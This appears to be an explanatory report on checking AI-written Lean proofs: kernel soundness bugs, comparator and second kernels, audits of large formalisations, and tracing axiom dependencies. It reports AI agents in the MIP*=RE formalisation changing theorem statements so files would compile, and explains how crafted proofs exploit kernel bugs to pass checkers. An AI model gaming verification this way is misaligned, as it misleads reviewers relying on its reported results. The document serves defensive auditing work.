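The reviewer has to protect more than the challenge file. In Reservoir's *lean-eval*, a set of test problems for AI provers, the solver may write only the submission and its helper files, not the challenge, the configuration, the build instructions or the short file connecting the submission to the challenge. A solver who could edit the configuration might add an axiom to the permitted list.

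Even with this check, the reviewer still assumes that Lean's logic is consistent, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that no bug or combination of bugs lets an invalid proof past all the kernels. The challenge file must also express the intended claim, and the reviewer can confirm this only by reading it carefully.

### Faster checks with AXLE and SafeVerify

A company training an AI prover may need to check thousands of attempts an hour, and comparator is slow. Axiom Math's set of Lean tools, AXLE, includes a command called `verify_proof` that checks a candidate proof against a formal statement. AXLE also offers comparator as a separate command, which Axiom Math's documentation page *comparator* describes as a "slower, more thorough version of verify_proof".

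The fast command therefore gives up some protection, and its acceptance can't replace exporting the proof and having other kernels check it away from the submission's own code. AXLE's documentation lists comparator support only for Lean 4.21.0, which predates all the kernel fixes of summer 2026, so a reviewer with an important proof should run a current comparator directly.

SafeVerify sits between the two. It compares the compiled submission with a compiled target file that contains the statement. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it guards against extra axioms, buggy tactics and programs that tamper with Lean's records. Several websites use it to check the verified code people submit. But it works on `.olean` files, so, like the replay tool, it is exposed to malformed ones.

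These tools are useful for discarding the many attempts that fail. Once an attempt has succeeded and somebody wants to rely on it, the extra time comparator takes matters little.

### Similar checks in Rocq, Agda and Isabelle

Other proof assistants have their own versions of the axiom list and the replay:

| Proof assistant | To see what a theorem assumes | To check the proof again |
|---|---|---|
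| Rocq | `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms and unfinished proofs behind a theorem | `rocqchk` rechecks compiled files |
| Agda | `--safe` rejects files that assume anything without proof or use features that could cause a contradiction | `--double-check` runs Agda's internal type checker over the finished terms |
| Isabelle | `thm_oracles` lists any outside tools and skipped proofs that a theorem relies on | Isabelle can export full proofs for a separate checker |

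None of these commands compares the theorem with a trusted statement. A reviewer can do that by writing the statement in a separate file and using the submitted theorem to prove it, but this doesn't provide comparator's protection against hostile code.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it because it exploited bugs in the checkers.

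The bug in Lean's kernel concerned nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel did not type-check one part of some unusual definitions of this kind, so an author could prove `False`, which should have no proof and from which every proposition follows.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the corrected version the same day, and the kernel now type-checks the part it used to skip.

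Nanoda did not have this bug. Kumar's proof got past it through an unrelated bug, which someone else had already reported and nanoda's developers had very recently fixed. The release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the kernel bug worked even against comparator, and urge anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. A reviewer with an old copy of nanoda could have followed the recommended procedure and still accepted the disproof.

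Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's original developers, discussed the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the Machine Logic blog. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but the title points to a difference in design. Isabelle's standard logic uses code outside the kernel to build data types from simpler notions, and the kernel checks the result. A mistake in that code will normally make a proof fail instead of letting Isabelle accept a false theorem.

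People disagree about how worrying the episode is. Kumar used the disproof to publicise a company built around Candle, a verified proof checker that he co-wrote. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that anyone who examined the proof, even Claude, could tell it was a cheat. But its author is betting that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The claim was startling, which must have helped reviewers, because a false proof of something everyone already believed would attract much less suspicion.

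### Other kernel bugs found in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of many that people found with the help of AI in 2026. A search in March had found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions containing undefined variables. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could exploit this only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the bug did not affect it.

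Lean's developers then went through the kernel looking for similar problems. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists three more soundness bugs:

- One was in the system that divides Lean code into modules.
- Another arose when a submission used names that clashed with the kernel's internal ones, and the kernel now rejects such names.
- A third came from the kernel's failure to recognise some types as propositions. Like the Collatz bug, it could fool comparator unless the user had also turned on an external kernel such as nanoda.

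In September the developers fixed three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal, but combined these results in a way that made later answers depend on the order of earlier questions. It now stores each answer separately. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this bug, and nanoda caught both.
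- The kernel sometimes continued when it could not tell whether something was a proposition. It now rejects such cases. Nanoda accepted the bad proof too, though the developers believe that lean4lean would not have.
- A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow and corrupt data. Lean now stops the counter before this happens. Kernels that do not run on Lean's own software, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

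That makes eight soundness bugs in under two months, counting the one in memory management. All three September bugs required a deliberately constructed input, and according to the release notes, they do not matter to people who check only their own work. So these bugs give little reason to doubt the theorems that mathematicians have proved in Lean. They matter much more for AI-written proofs, because AI systems have shown they can find such bugs.

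### Why two checkers may miss the same bad proof

Adding a second kernel seems to make an error very unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that each kernel misses one bad proof in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same bad proof one time in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses are shared because both have the same blind spot. Shared misses then occur once in 10,000 cases. The remaining misses coincide by chance less than once in a million cases, so both checkers still fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times the rate in the first calculation. A third checker with the same blind spot would not catch the shared misses.

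Different checkers sometimes accept the same invalid proof. Their developers may have copied code, followed the same description of Lean's logic, or misunderstood the same difficult rule. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many kernels on the same tests, gives some idea of how often this happens. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries and 97 invalid proofs. Six entries accepted the same invalid proof, which tests a rule about nested inductive types. Two of the six are versions of metalean and two others are nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, so the six seem to represent only four separate projects.

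One of the six is a kernel that an AI agent wrote by itself, using Claude Code. Its description on Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel* calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet it accepts two of the invalid proofs. Having AI systems write many new kernels won't necessarily produce independent ones, so a reviewer choosing a second kernel should ask where its code came from. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota*, the page for another entry, states that its developers wrote it from scratch and did not start from nanoda.

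The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each reject all 97 invalid proofs. This is reassuring about known bugs, but the tests can include only problems somebody has already thought of.

The calculation also assumes that bad proofs arrive at random. Someone trying to get a bad proof past the checkers can run both of them before submitting, discard every attempt that fails, and submit only one that passes. The average rate of one in 1,000 doesn't apply to a proof selected this way.

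An attacker can also fool two checkers that don't share a bug. Suppose it takes about 1,000 attempts to find a bug in each. The attacker can search for the two bugs separately and then put both exploits in one file, which takes about 2,000 attempts instead of the million that independence seemed to require. Not every pair of exploits will fit together, but Kumar's disproof combined two unrelated bugs in this way. Training an AI prover to satisfy a particular set of checkers can amount to a similar search, even if nobody intends an attack.

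Extra kernels are still worth using, because an attacker has to find another bug for each one. They also take little processor time. In the Arena's measurements, checking all of Mathlib takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel and 16 with nanoda. A reviewer can also keep the exported proof and recheck it with updated kernels whenever someone fixes a soundness bug. A proof that depended on the bug should then fail.

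However, a rejection does not prove that anyone cheated. Lean4lean rejected seven of the Arena's valid proofs, including a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that both the official kernel and nanoda accept. When kernels disagree, someone has to find the step that caused the disagreement and work out which kernel is right.

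## Auditing proofs that are too long to read or exist only in prose

Mathematicians and AI companies have applied most of these checks to several AI-written proofs. The largest proofs run to millions of lines of Lean, so the auditors had to choose which few lines a person should read. A kernel can't check a proof that exists only in prose, so the audit depends entirely on how well people or AI systems read it.

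### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, including 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem.

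The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that checks each proof separately and assumes that the theorems cited in it are true. This lets many agents work at once, but a full set of "Proved" marks isn't yet a proof. If theorem A cites B and B cites A, both can pass even if both are false. When the last mark appeared, on 17 August, one Claude agent told staff to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

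Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built everything as a single Lean project. That build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms. The team then ran comparator and nanoda, which both accepted the proof. The team had patched nanoda to run faster and published the patches, which Anthropic says leave nanoda's rules unchanged.

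Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and checked it for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, and Buzzard read them and found that they defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs.

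This was a sensible use of a person's time, since code that redefines notation or tampers with Lean's records would normally appear in lines of that kind. But Buzzard saw only what the agent flagged. An exploit can also be in a definition, as in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so the search couldn't replace a second kernel. Buzzard also reported that OpenAI's models had found no soundness bugs in the version of Lean used. That sort of assurance goes out of date quickly, as the soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in September show.

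Buzzard already put the odds that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9 per cent, so the result was hardly in doubt. The Lean proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, as Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Anyone who wants to understand the argument can read that exposition instead of the Lean proof.

The intermediate theorems need more caution. The proof includes results named after Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases needed for the argument, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The documentation also says that nobody has refereed the code as mathematics. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word.

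### A core theorem behind MIP\* = RE

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a minute to read because it uses only elementary arithmetic. Other theorems depend on long chains of definitions, which an AI system may have written itself. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of such a theorem.

MIP\* = RE is a theorem about a referee who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. It implies that if a program halts, the provers can convince the referee that it does, although no program can solve the halting problem. The proof relies on a test of whether the provers answer as if they were evaluating a low-degree polynomial. A gap in the analysis of an earlier version of this test affected the original proof, so the replacement was an obvious candidate for formalisation.

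AI agents formalised the analysis of the new test in 63 days and 126,367 lines of Lean. The automated audit contained 68 assertions that selected declarations use only the standard axioms, and 228 that they contain no unproved steps. A comparator check matched the main theorem to a separate target statement. A co-author of the original paper on the test then read the main theorem with the team, along with all the definitions behind it, down to Lean's built-in primitives. These readers knew the subject well but were not outsiders.

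The human reading was necessary because agents had repeatedly made files compile by changing what they were supposed to prove. On 29 April only one `sorry` was left, in the main theorem, yet 114 of the 283 target declarations were not fully formalised. Some lemmas assumed that an object existed when they were supposed to construct it. Such an assumption doesn't appear in an axiom list, because it is a hypothesis of the theorem rather than an axiom.

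In one case, the paper proves that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a matrix expression, but the agents had defined the sum as that expression, which made the equation true by definition. Another lemma required projectors (a type of quantum measurement operator) close to a given measurement, but a projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space could satisfy the Lean version.

Restoring the intended statements raised the number of placeholders from one to ten, even though it brought the project closer to a real proof. The team also wrote one scanner for names suggesting that a result had been assumed, and another for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. Run on old copies of the code, the final version of the first scanner flagged 63 declarations in the copy from 6 May and none from 11 May.

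The work also exposed mistakes in the published proof. The team wrote 25 notes on places where the Lean code and the paper disagreed, and people decided which of the two to correct. For example, the paper required a sampling parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d the degree. This allowed k to be 0 when d is 0, and a later step needs k to be at least 400md. The paper also left an error term of ζ₁ unchanged after a substitution, although the proposition it cites adds √ζ₂. The corrected theorem has stricter conditions on k but the same conclusion.

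### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier human proof to support it. He released it on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note, so the case for believing it rested on its 17 million lines of Lean.

The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. In Mathlib's version, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign it one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge did not have to write his own.

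Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and con-leche separately confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several kernels then checked the export. Some press accounts, including Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, credit the checking to the Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, but the FRO endorsed a joint statement by the two communities.

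*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the audit check by check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, so the same family of AI models helped with both the proof and the audit. But he published the exported proof, the logs, and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 GB of memory can repeat the main checks.

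All 175,187 modules compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them all on replay. The only axioms listed were Lean's three standard ones. Nanoda accepted the full export in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 threads. The con-leche result is especially valuable because con-leche has been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof, so its result also addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself is flawed.

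Some runs ended without a verdict. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither outcome is evidence against the proof, though a reviewer who looked only for a "pass" might think so.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that two of Sutherland's checks, the full comparator run and the official kernel's replay of the whole export, had not finished by 22 November. The communities had listed the official kernel among the successful checkers a day earlier, perhaps based on someone else's run. The discrepancy matters little, because that kernel had already accepted every module in Sutherland's replay.

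The communities have "full confidence" that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Sutherland's checks also cover four related theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. They do not cover the wider class of functions that mathematicians often include in the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

People can be confident in the proof without understanding it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years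 and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft explaining the proof's methods.

### The human audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with prose proofs and Lean proofs of the main theorems. A Lean proof may differ from the prose, as it did for Navier–Stokes, so the prose needed its own review. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) assesses how much of that review people had done by 27 August.

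They did not reconstruct the ten proofs. They read 18 reports on individual chapters, at least one for each result, and sorted the reviewers' findings into four kinds:

- a confirmed error, such as a false statement or a counterexample
- an unresolved gap, where the proof does not adequately justify a necessary step
- a missing derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim
- incomplete checking, where the reviewer did not go deep enough to reach a verdict

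No confirmed error in a main result remained, but this does not mean that people have verified the proofs, because the reviewers reconstructed only parts of them. In Chapter 1, for instance, one reviewer recalculated the central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, but did not derive all the estimates behind it. Reviewers also accepted some theorems from the literature without rechecking them. One reviewer of Chapter 3 warned that the conventions in such theorems must match those in the new proof.

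The most serious reservation concerns Chapter 8, on a conjecture by Ehrhart about volumes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another found no counterexample but asked for major revisions because they found several analytic passages too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the checking of this chapter as incomplete.

An objection to Chapter 6 was wrong because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar from a formula. The chapter uses a condition on the probability of failure, written with a bar over the event of success. Without the bar, the formula referred to the probability of success, and that version has a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

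Later research supports some of the results with other proofs. Chapter 7 shows that it is hard to approximate the closest point of an n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of n^(1/400). Song has since proved this for the larger factor n^(1/8−ε), which implies OpenAI's result if the definitions and assumptions match. In Chapter 4, OpenAI refutes a conjecture of Alain Connes with an infinite family of groups. Zhou independently found one pair of groups that refutes it. That pair would still refute the conjecture if OpenAI's proof failed, but it does not establish the infinite family.

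Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project and worked on the Chapter 6 report, and acknowledge that they are not independent of the material they assess. They also caution that the 18 reports did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers.

### Reviewing 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, which leaves the 719 that Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to a November post on the Xena blog, so roughly 400 had only a prose proof.

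The ten August results received 18 reports in about four weeks, and parts of the proofs still went unchecked. The same coverage for 400 papers would take more than 700 reports. Reviewers can't safely skim the proofs, since one wrong sign can ruin a proof even when every other line looks right.

For the 325 or so papers with code, the kernels can check the derivations while reviewers concentrate on the statements. AI systems could formalise the rest. Mehta reports that Axiom Math's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages centred on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. But people would still have to compare each formal statement with its paper, because agents in the MIP\* project often changed statements to get a proof accepted. Meanwhile, reviewers need a way to decide which prose proofs to read first.

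### Making a model expand each step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests a method in which a language model rewrites every step of a proof in more detail, keeping the original line of reasoning. If the model cannot fill in a step, the step may contain a gap. The more obvious alternative is to give the model the whole proof and ask whether it is correct.

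Suppose a proof moves from ax = ay to x = y. A model reading quickly might accept this. To expand the step, it has to write "divide both sides by a", which requires a ≠ 0, and then find where the proof established that. For each step, the model lists what it takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from the literature, and what it treats as routine background. It must prove any outside theorem it uses or give a precise source, and check that the theorem applies.

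Each step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" when the model has justified every part of the expansion. The model needs definite evidence to mark a step "flawed", such as a case where a = 0, and must then reconsider whether the problem is real or just an unstated convention. The system accepts a proof only if every step is verified. It rejects the proof once it confirms a flaw, or after five attempts in a row without progress.

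The test used 21 proofs from First Proof, a set of research-level problems for AI systems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 flawed. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | Flawed proofs accepted (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judging the whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4 judging the whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4 judging one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
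| Codex 5.4 expanding each step | 0 | 3 |

Expansion was the only method that accepted no flawed proofs, but it rejected three valid ones, one more than reading sentence by sentence did. Both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. Two of these three valid proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allowed those entries to be zero, though specialists normally assume that they are positive.

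Ten flawed proofs are also too few to show that the false acceptance rate is close to zero. A method that accepted a quarter of all flawed proofs would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all ten. The repeated runs add little evidence, because they used the same proofs and produced the same verdicts.

Sun found that a simpler method did better still: Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof solutions on the internet; Sun had discarded Codex runs whose logs showed exposure to them. That may be right, but the experiment cannot rule out that asking for flaws works as well as expansion. A clearer advantage of expansion is that it leaves a written justification for every step, which a person can check.

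The method would be most useful for deciding which papers in a large batch people should read first. Suppose that 20 of the 400 prose-only papers are flawed and that the rates in Sun's test hold. The system would reject all 20, along with about 104 valid papers, so people would examine about 124 papers first. Only a language model would have checked the other 276.

### What machines and people checked

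The last column lists what nobody appears to have checked, judging by the published records.

| Case | Checked by machine | Checked by people | Checked by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Every declaration, the axioms and the match with a trusted statement | The one-line statement and about 100 lines of other code | The 13 million lines as readable mathematics |
| Core theorem behind MIP\* = RE | The proofs, the axioms and the match with a target statement | The main theorem, its definitions and the disagreements with the paper | The full Lean proof, line by line |
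| Riemann hypothesis | Every declaration, the axioms and the match with Mathlib's statement | Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis | The whole argument as readable mathematics |
| OpenAI's ten proofs | Lean versions of the main results | Parts of every prose chapter | Some analytic steps in the prose of Chapter 8 |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean code for about 45 per cent | No overall record | An unknown share of the roughly 400 prose-only papers |

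## Tracing which theorems depend on non-constructive axioms

The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis both depend on only Lean's three standard axioms. That rules out a leftover `sorry` or an added axiom, but it gives very little information about where either proof stops being constructive. To find that out, an auditor has to trace which theorems depend on choice and which lemmas introduce it.

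### How a tool computes a footprint

When Lean accepts a theorem, it stores the statement and the proof object, which together refer to every earlier theorem, definition and axiom the theorem uses. A tool can treat these as nodes in a graph, with an arrow from each node to everything it refers to. To compute a footprint, the tool starts at the theorem, follows every arrow, and records each axiom it reaches. It keeps a list of the nodes it has seen so that it examines each one only once.

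Suppose an engineer proves a theorem called `safe_limit`. Leaving out ordinary definitions, the graph has five nodes:

- `safe_limit` uses the lemmas `limit_exists` and `limit_order`.
- `limit_exists` uses `limit_order` and the axiom `Classical.choice`.
- `limit_order` uses the axiom `propext`.

The walk takes five steps:

| Step | Node examined | New nodes it leads to | Axioms found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
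| 1 | `safe_limit` | `limit_exists`, `limit_order` | none |
| 2 | `limit_exists` | `Classical.choice` | none |
| 3 | `limit_order` | `propext` | none |
| 4 | `Classical.choice` | none | `Classical.choice` |
| 5 | `propext` | none | `Classical.choice`, `propext` |

`safe_limit` depends on both axioms, while `limit_order` depends only on `propext`. Choice therefore enters through `limit_exists`, even if choice never appears in the engineer's own proof of `safe_limit`.

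Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but not the steps that lead to them. Vince Gonzalez's 2026 tool *gonzalgo* also finds the shortest path from a theorem to an axiom. For the Mathlib theorem `Int.mem_box`, the path runs through an auxiliary proof to `Classical.propDecidable`, which uses the axiom of choice to treat every proposition as if a procedure could decide it.

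The tool also labels each arrow as coming from a theorem's statement or from its proof. A different proof may avoid an arrow that comes from the proof. But if the statement is about a function defined using choice, every proof of it will have choice in its footprint. When Gonzalez traced Lean 4.32.1 with Mathlib, 324,808 theorems depended on choice, which entered at only 144 points. Of those theorems, 69,571 had statements free of choice. New proofs alone could remove choice from at most that many theorems, and probably from far fewer, because some of them need choice.

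Tracing tools can also miss axioms. Gonzalez warns that in Lean 4.32 a program that reads theorems in the most obvious way gets no proofs, so it traces only the statements and underreports the library's use of axioms. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which proves properties of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, explains that the standard command, `#print axioms`, can omit axioms that a theorem reaches through imported inductive types. The project's team had reported this to Lean's developers, and the issue was still open in October 2026. The team wrote their own script, which walked the dependency graph from all 102,116 constants in their library and reached only the three standard axioms. An audit of an important proof should include a similar check rather than rely on a single command.

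### Why Lean lists choice when a proof uses excluded middle

In Lean, excluded middle is a theorem, `Classical.em`, proved by Diaconescu's argument. A trace that reaches `Classical.em` continues into that proof and collects the axioms used there. For example, *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026), a note for a Lean course, proves "P or not P" with `by_cases`, the usual tactic for splitting a proof into two cases, and `#print axioms` returns all three standard axioms.

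Going through the argument as Lean's textbook presents it shows where each of them comes from:

| Step | Axiom needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Given p, let U(x) mean "x is True, or p holds" and V(x) mean "x is False, or p holds" | none |
| 2. Observe that U holds of True and V holds of False, so each holds of something | none |
| 3. Pick a u with U(u) and a v with V(v) | `Classical.choice` |
| 4. Read off from U(u) and V(v) that either p holds, or u is True and v is False and so they differ | none |
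| 5. Show that if p holds, U and V are the same property, since both hold of everything | `propext`, `Quot.sound` |
| 6. Conclude that if p holds, u equals v, because picking from the same property gives the same result | none |
| 7. Combine steps 4 and 6: either p holds, or u and v differ and p cannot hold | none |

Step 5 needs two axioms. The first, `propext`, turns the equivalent propositions U(x) and V(x) into equal ones. The step then treats U and V as the same property because they agree on every x, and Lean proves the principle that allows this from the second axiom, `Quot.sound`.

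Choice does not give excluded middle without step 5. Park (2026) showed this in *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* by building a model in which choice holds and excluded middle fails. In the model, each proposition becomes true at some stage (0, 1, 2 and so on) or never does. A proposition that becomes true at stage 0 and another that becomes true at stage 1 are equivalent from stage 1 onwards, but they are never equal, so `propext` fails. If p becomes true at some stage, "p or not p" holds only from that stage onwards. There is no last stage, so there is no stage at which "p or not p" holds for every p. The model satisfies most of the other rules of Lean's logic.

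If a proof's footprint contains `Classical.choice` but not `propext`, an auditor can rule out that the proof used `Classical.em`, which depends on `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

### What a footprint leaves out

When all three axioms are present, the footprint doesn't distinguish a proof that uses only excluded middle from one that uses the full strength of choice. Riccardo Brasca ran into this problem while trying to free parts of Mathlib from choice. In the discussion he started, *Make mathlib less dependent on choice* (Brasca, 2026), François Dorais separated three levels. `Classical.em` is the weakest, `Classical.propDecidable` is stronger because a definition can branch on its answer, and `Classical.choice` is the strongest. `#print axioms` can list only the last, because the other two aren't axioms.

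An auditor can get around this by searching the graph for `Classical.em` itself, or by following Dorais's suggestion and building a modified copy of Lean in which excluded middle is a separate axiom. Metamath, another proof checker, shows how much difference a separate axiom might make. Its main library, set.mm, is also classical, but it takes classical logic and choice as separate axioms. According to *gonzalgo*'s figures, 1.22 per cent of its 47,621 theorems depend on choice, compared with well over half of Mathlib's. The libraries also differ in content and style, but much of the gap probably arises because Lean derives excluded middle from choice.

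Principles weaker than excluded middle disappear into choice too. Washburn and Zlatanović (2026), in *The δ-Calculus*, study rules that treat some natural numbers as equal and respect addition, as a clock does when it treats 14 as 2. Any such rule, unless it is ordinary equality, repeats with a fixed period from some point on. How much logic the proof needs depends on what one knows about the rule:

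- If there is a test for whether the rule equates two given numbers, and an example of two different numbers that it equates, a limited search finds the period. This needs no classical principle.
- If there is a test but no example, only the knowledge that the rule is not ordinary equality, the proof needs Markov's principle. This says that a search succeeds if it is impossible for it to fail forever.
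- If there is no test, the proof needs excluded middle.

Washburn and Zlatanović prove that neither of the last two requirements can be weakened. A Lean user who took both principles from the standard library would see only `Classical.choice` in each case. To distinguish the two principles, Washburn and Zlatanović also wrote versions that take the relevant principle as a hypothesis, and the axiom footprints of these versions do not include choice.

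That works because an axiom footprint never includes hypotheses, as the MIP\* = RE audit showed. *A Lean 4 Verification Report for Completing the Arakawa–Moreau Conjecture* (2026) acknowledges that some of its theorems take results from outside the formalisation as hypotheses. Their conclusions therefore depend on those results being correct, although `#print axioms` reports nothing unusual.

A footprint also describes the recorded proof, not the theorem. Even if that proof uses choice, another proof of the same theorem might not. If the footprint doesn't include choice, though, the theorem can be proved without it, because Lean has checked such a proof.

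Lean cannot express "P has a proof without choice" as an ordinary property of P. In Brasca's discussion, Aaron Liu pointed out that Lean's axioms make every proposition equal to either True or False. A property of propositions can therefore depend only on whether the proposition is true, so it must hold of all propositions, of none, of only the true ones or of only the false ones. None of these means "provable without choice", so an outside program has to inspect the proof itself.

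Comparing two proofs of the same result can show that one assumes too much. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) formalises Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, where it matters a great deal which postulates each conclusion needs. The paper describes using `#print axioms` to find three unneeded dependencies, which were then removed. Comparing the command's output with the postulates cited in an earlier Isabelle version revealed two of the three.

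### Choice that automation brings in by accident

Arshak Parsa was defining the real numbers in Lean when the definition turned out to depend on choice. In Parsa (2025), in *Omega adds unnecessary axioms*, the cause was a set of library lemmas that Lean's developers had proved with `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic with whole numbers. One was `Nat.add_eq_right`, which states that for natural numbers a + b = b exactly when a = 0. Parsa compared three proofs of it:

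| Proof | Footprint |
|---|---|
| The library's proof, using `omega` | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` |
| Split into two implications, then `omega` for each | `propext`, `Quot.sound` |
| Written by hand from simpler lemmas | `propext` |

No mathematician would expect this fact to need the axiom of choice. But Henrik Böving replied that Lean's core team does not consider such dependencies a problem or think removing them is worth the time. That is a reasonable priority, since nearly all of Lean's users accept classical logic, but it means that an auditor looking for flagged steps has to sift out many false alarms.

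Gonzalez later found the cause. Some of the lemmas that `omega` uses require a procedure that decides whether a proposition is true. For a ≤ b on natural numbers, Lean has a real procedure, which compares the two numbers. But for six of these lemmas, `omega` always supplies `Classical.propDecidable` without checking whether a real procedure exists. The resulting proofs are correct, but they depend on choice unnecessarily.

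To test this, Gonzalez searched Lean and Mathlib and found 805 places where a proof used a classical decision although a real procedure was available. 280 declarations depended on choice only through such places, and `omega` was responsible in 276 of them. Gonzalez then put the real procedure into all 280 stored proofs and submitted the results to Lean's kernel, which accepted the 276 where `omega` was responsible and rejected the other four. After the change, 275 of the declarations no longer depended on choice.

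This is good evidence that `omega` was the cause, since the kernel checked every replacement. But the 275 declarations are fewer than one in a thousand of the theorems in Lean and Mathlib that depend on choice, so repairing `omega` would still leave nearly all of them dependent on it.

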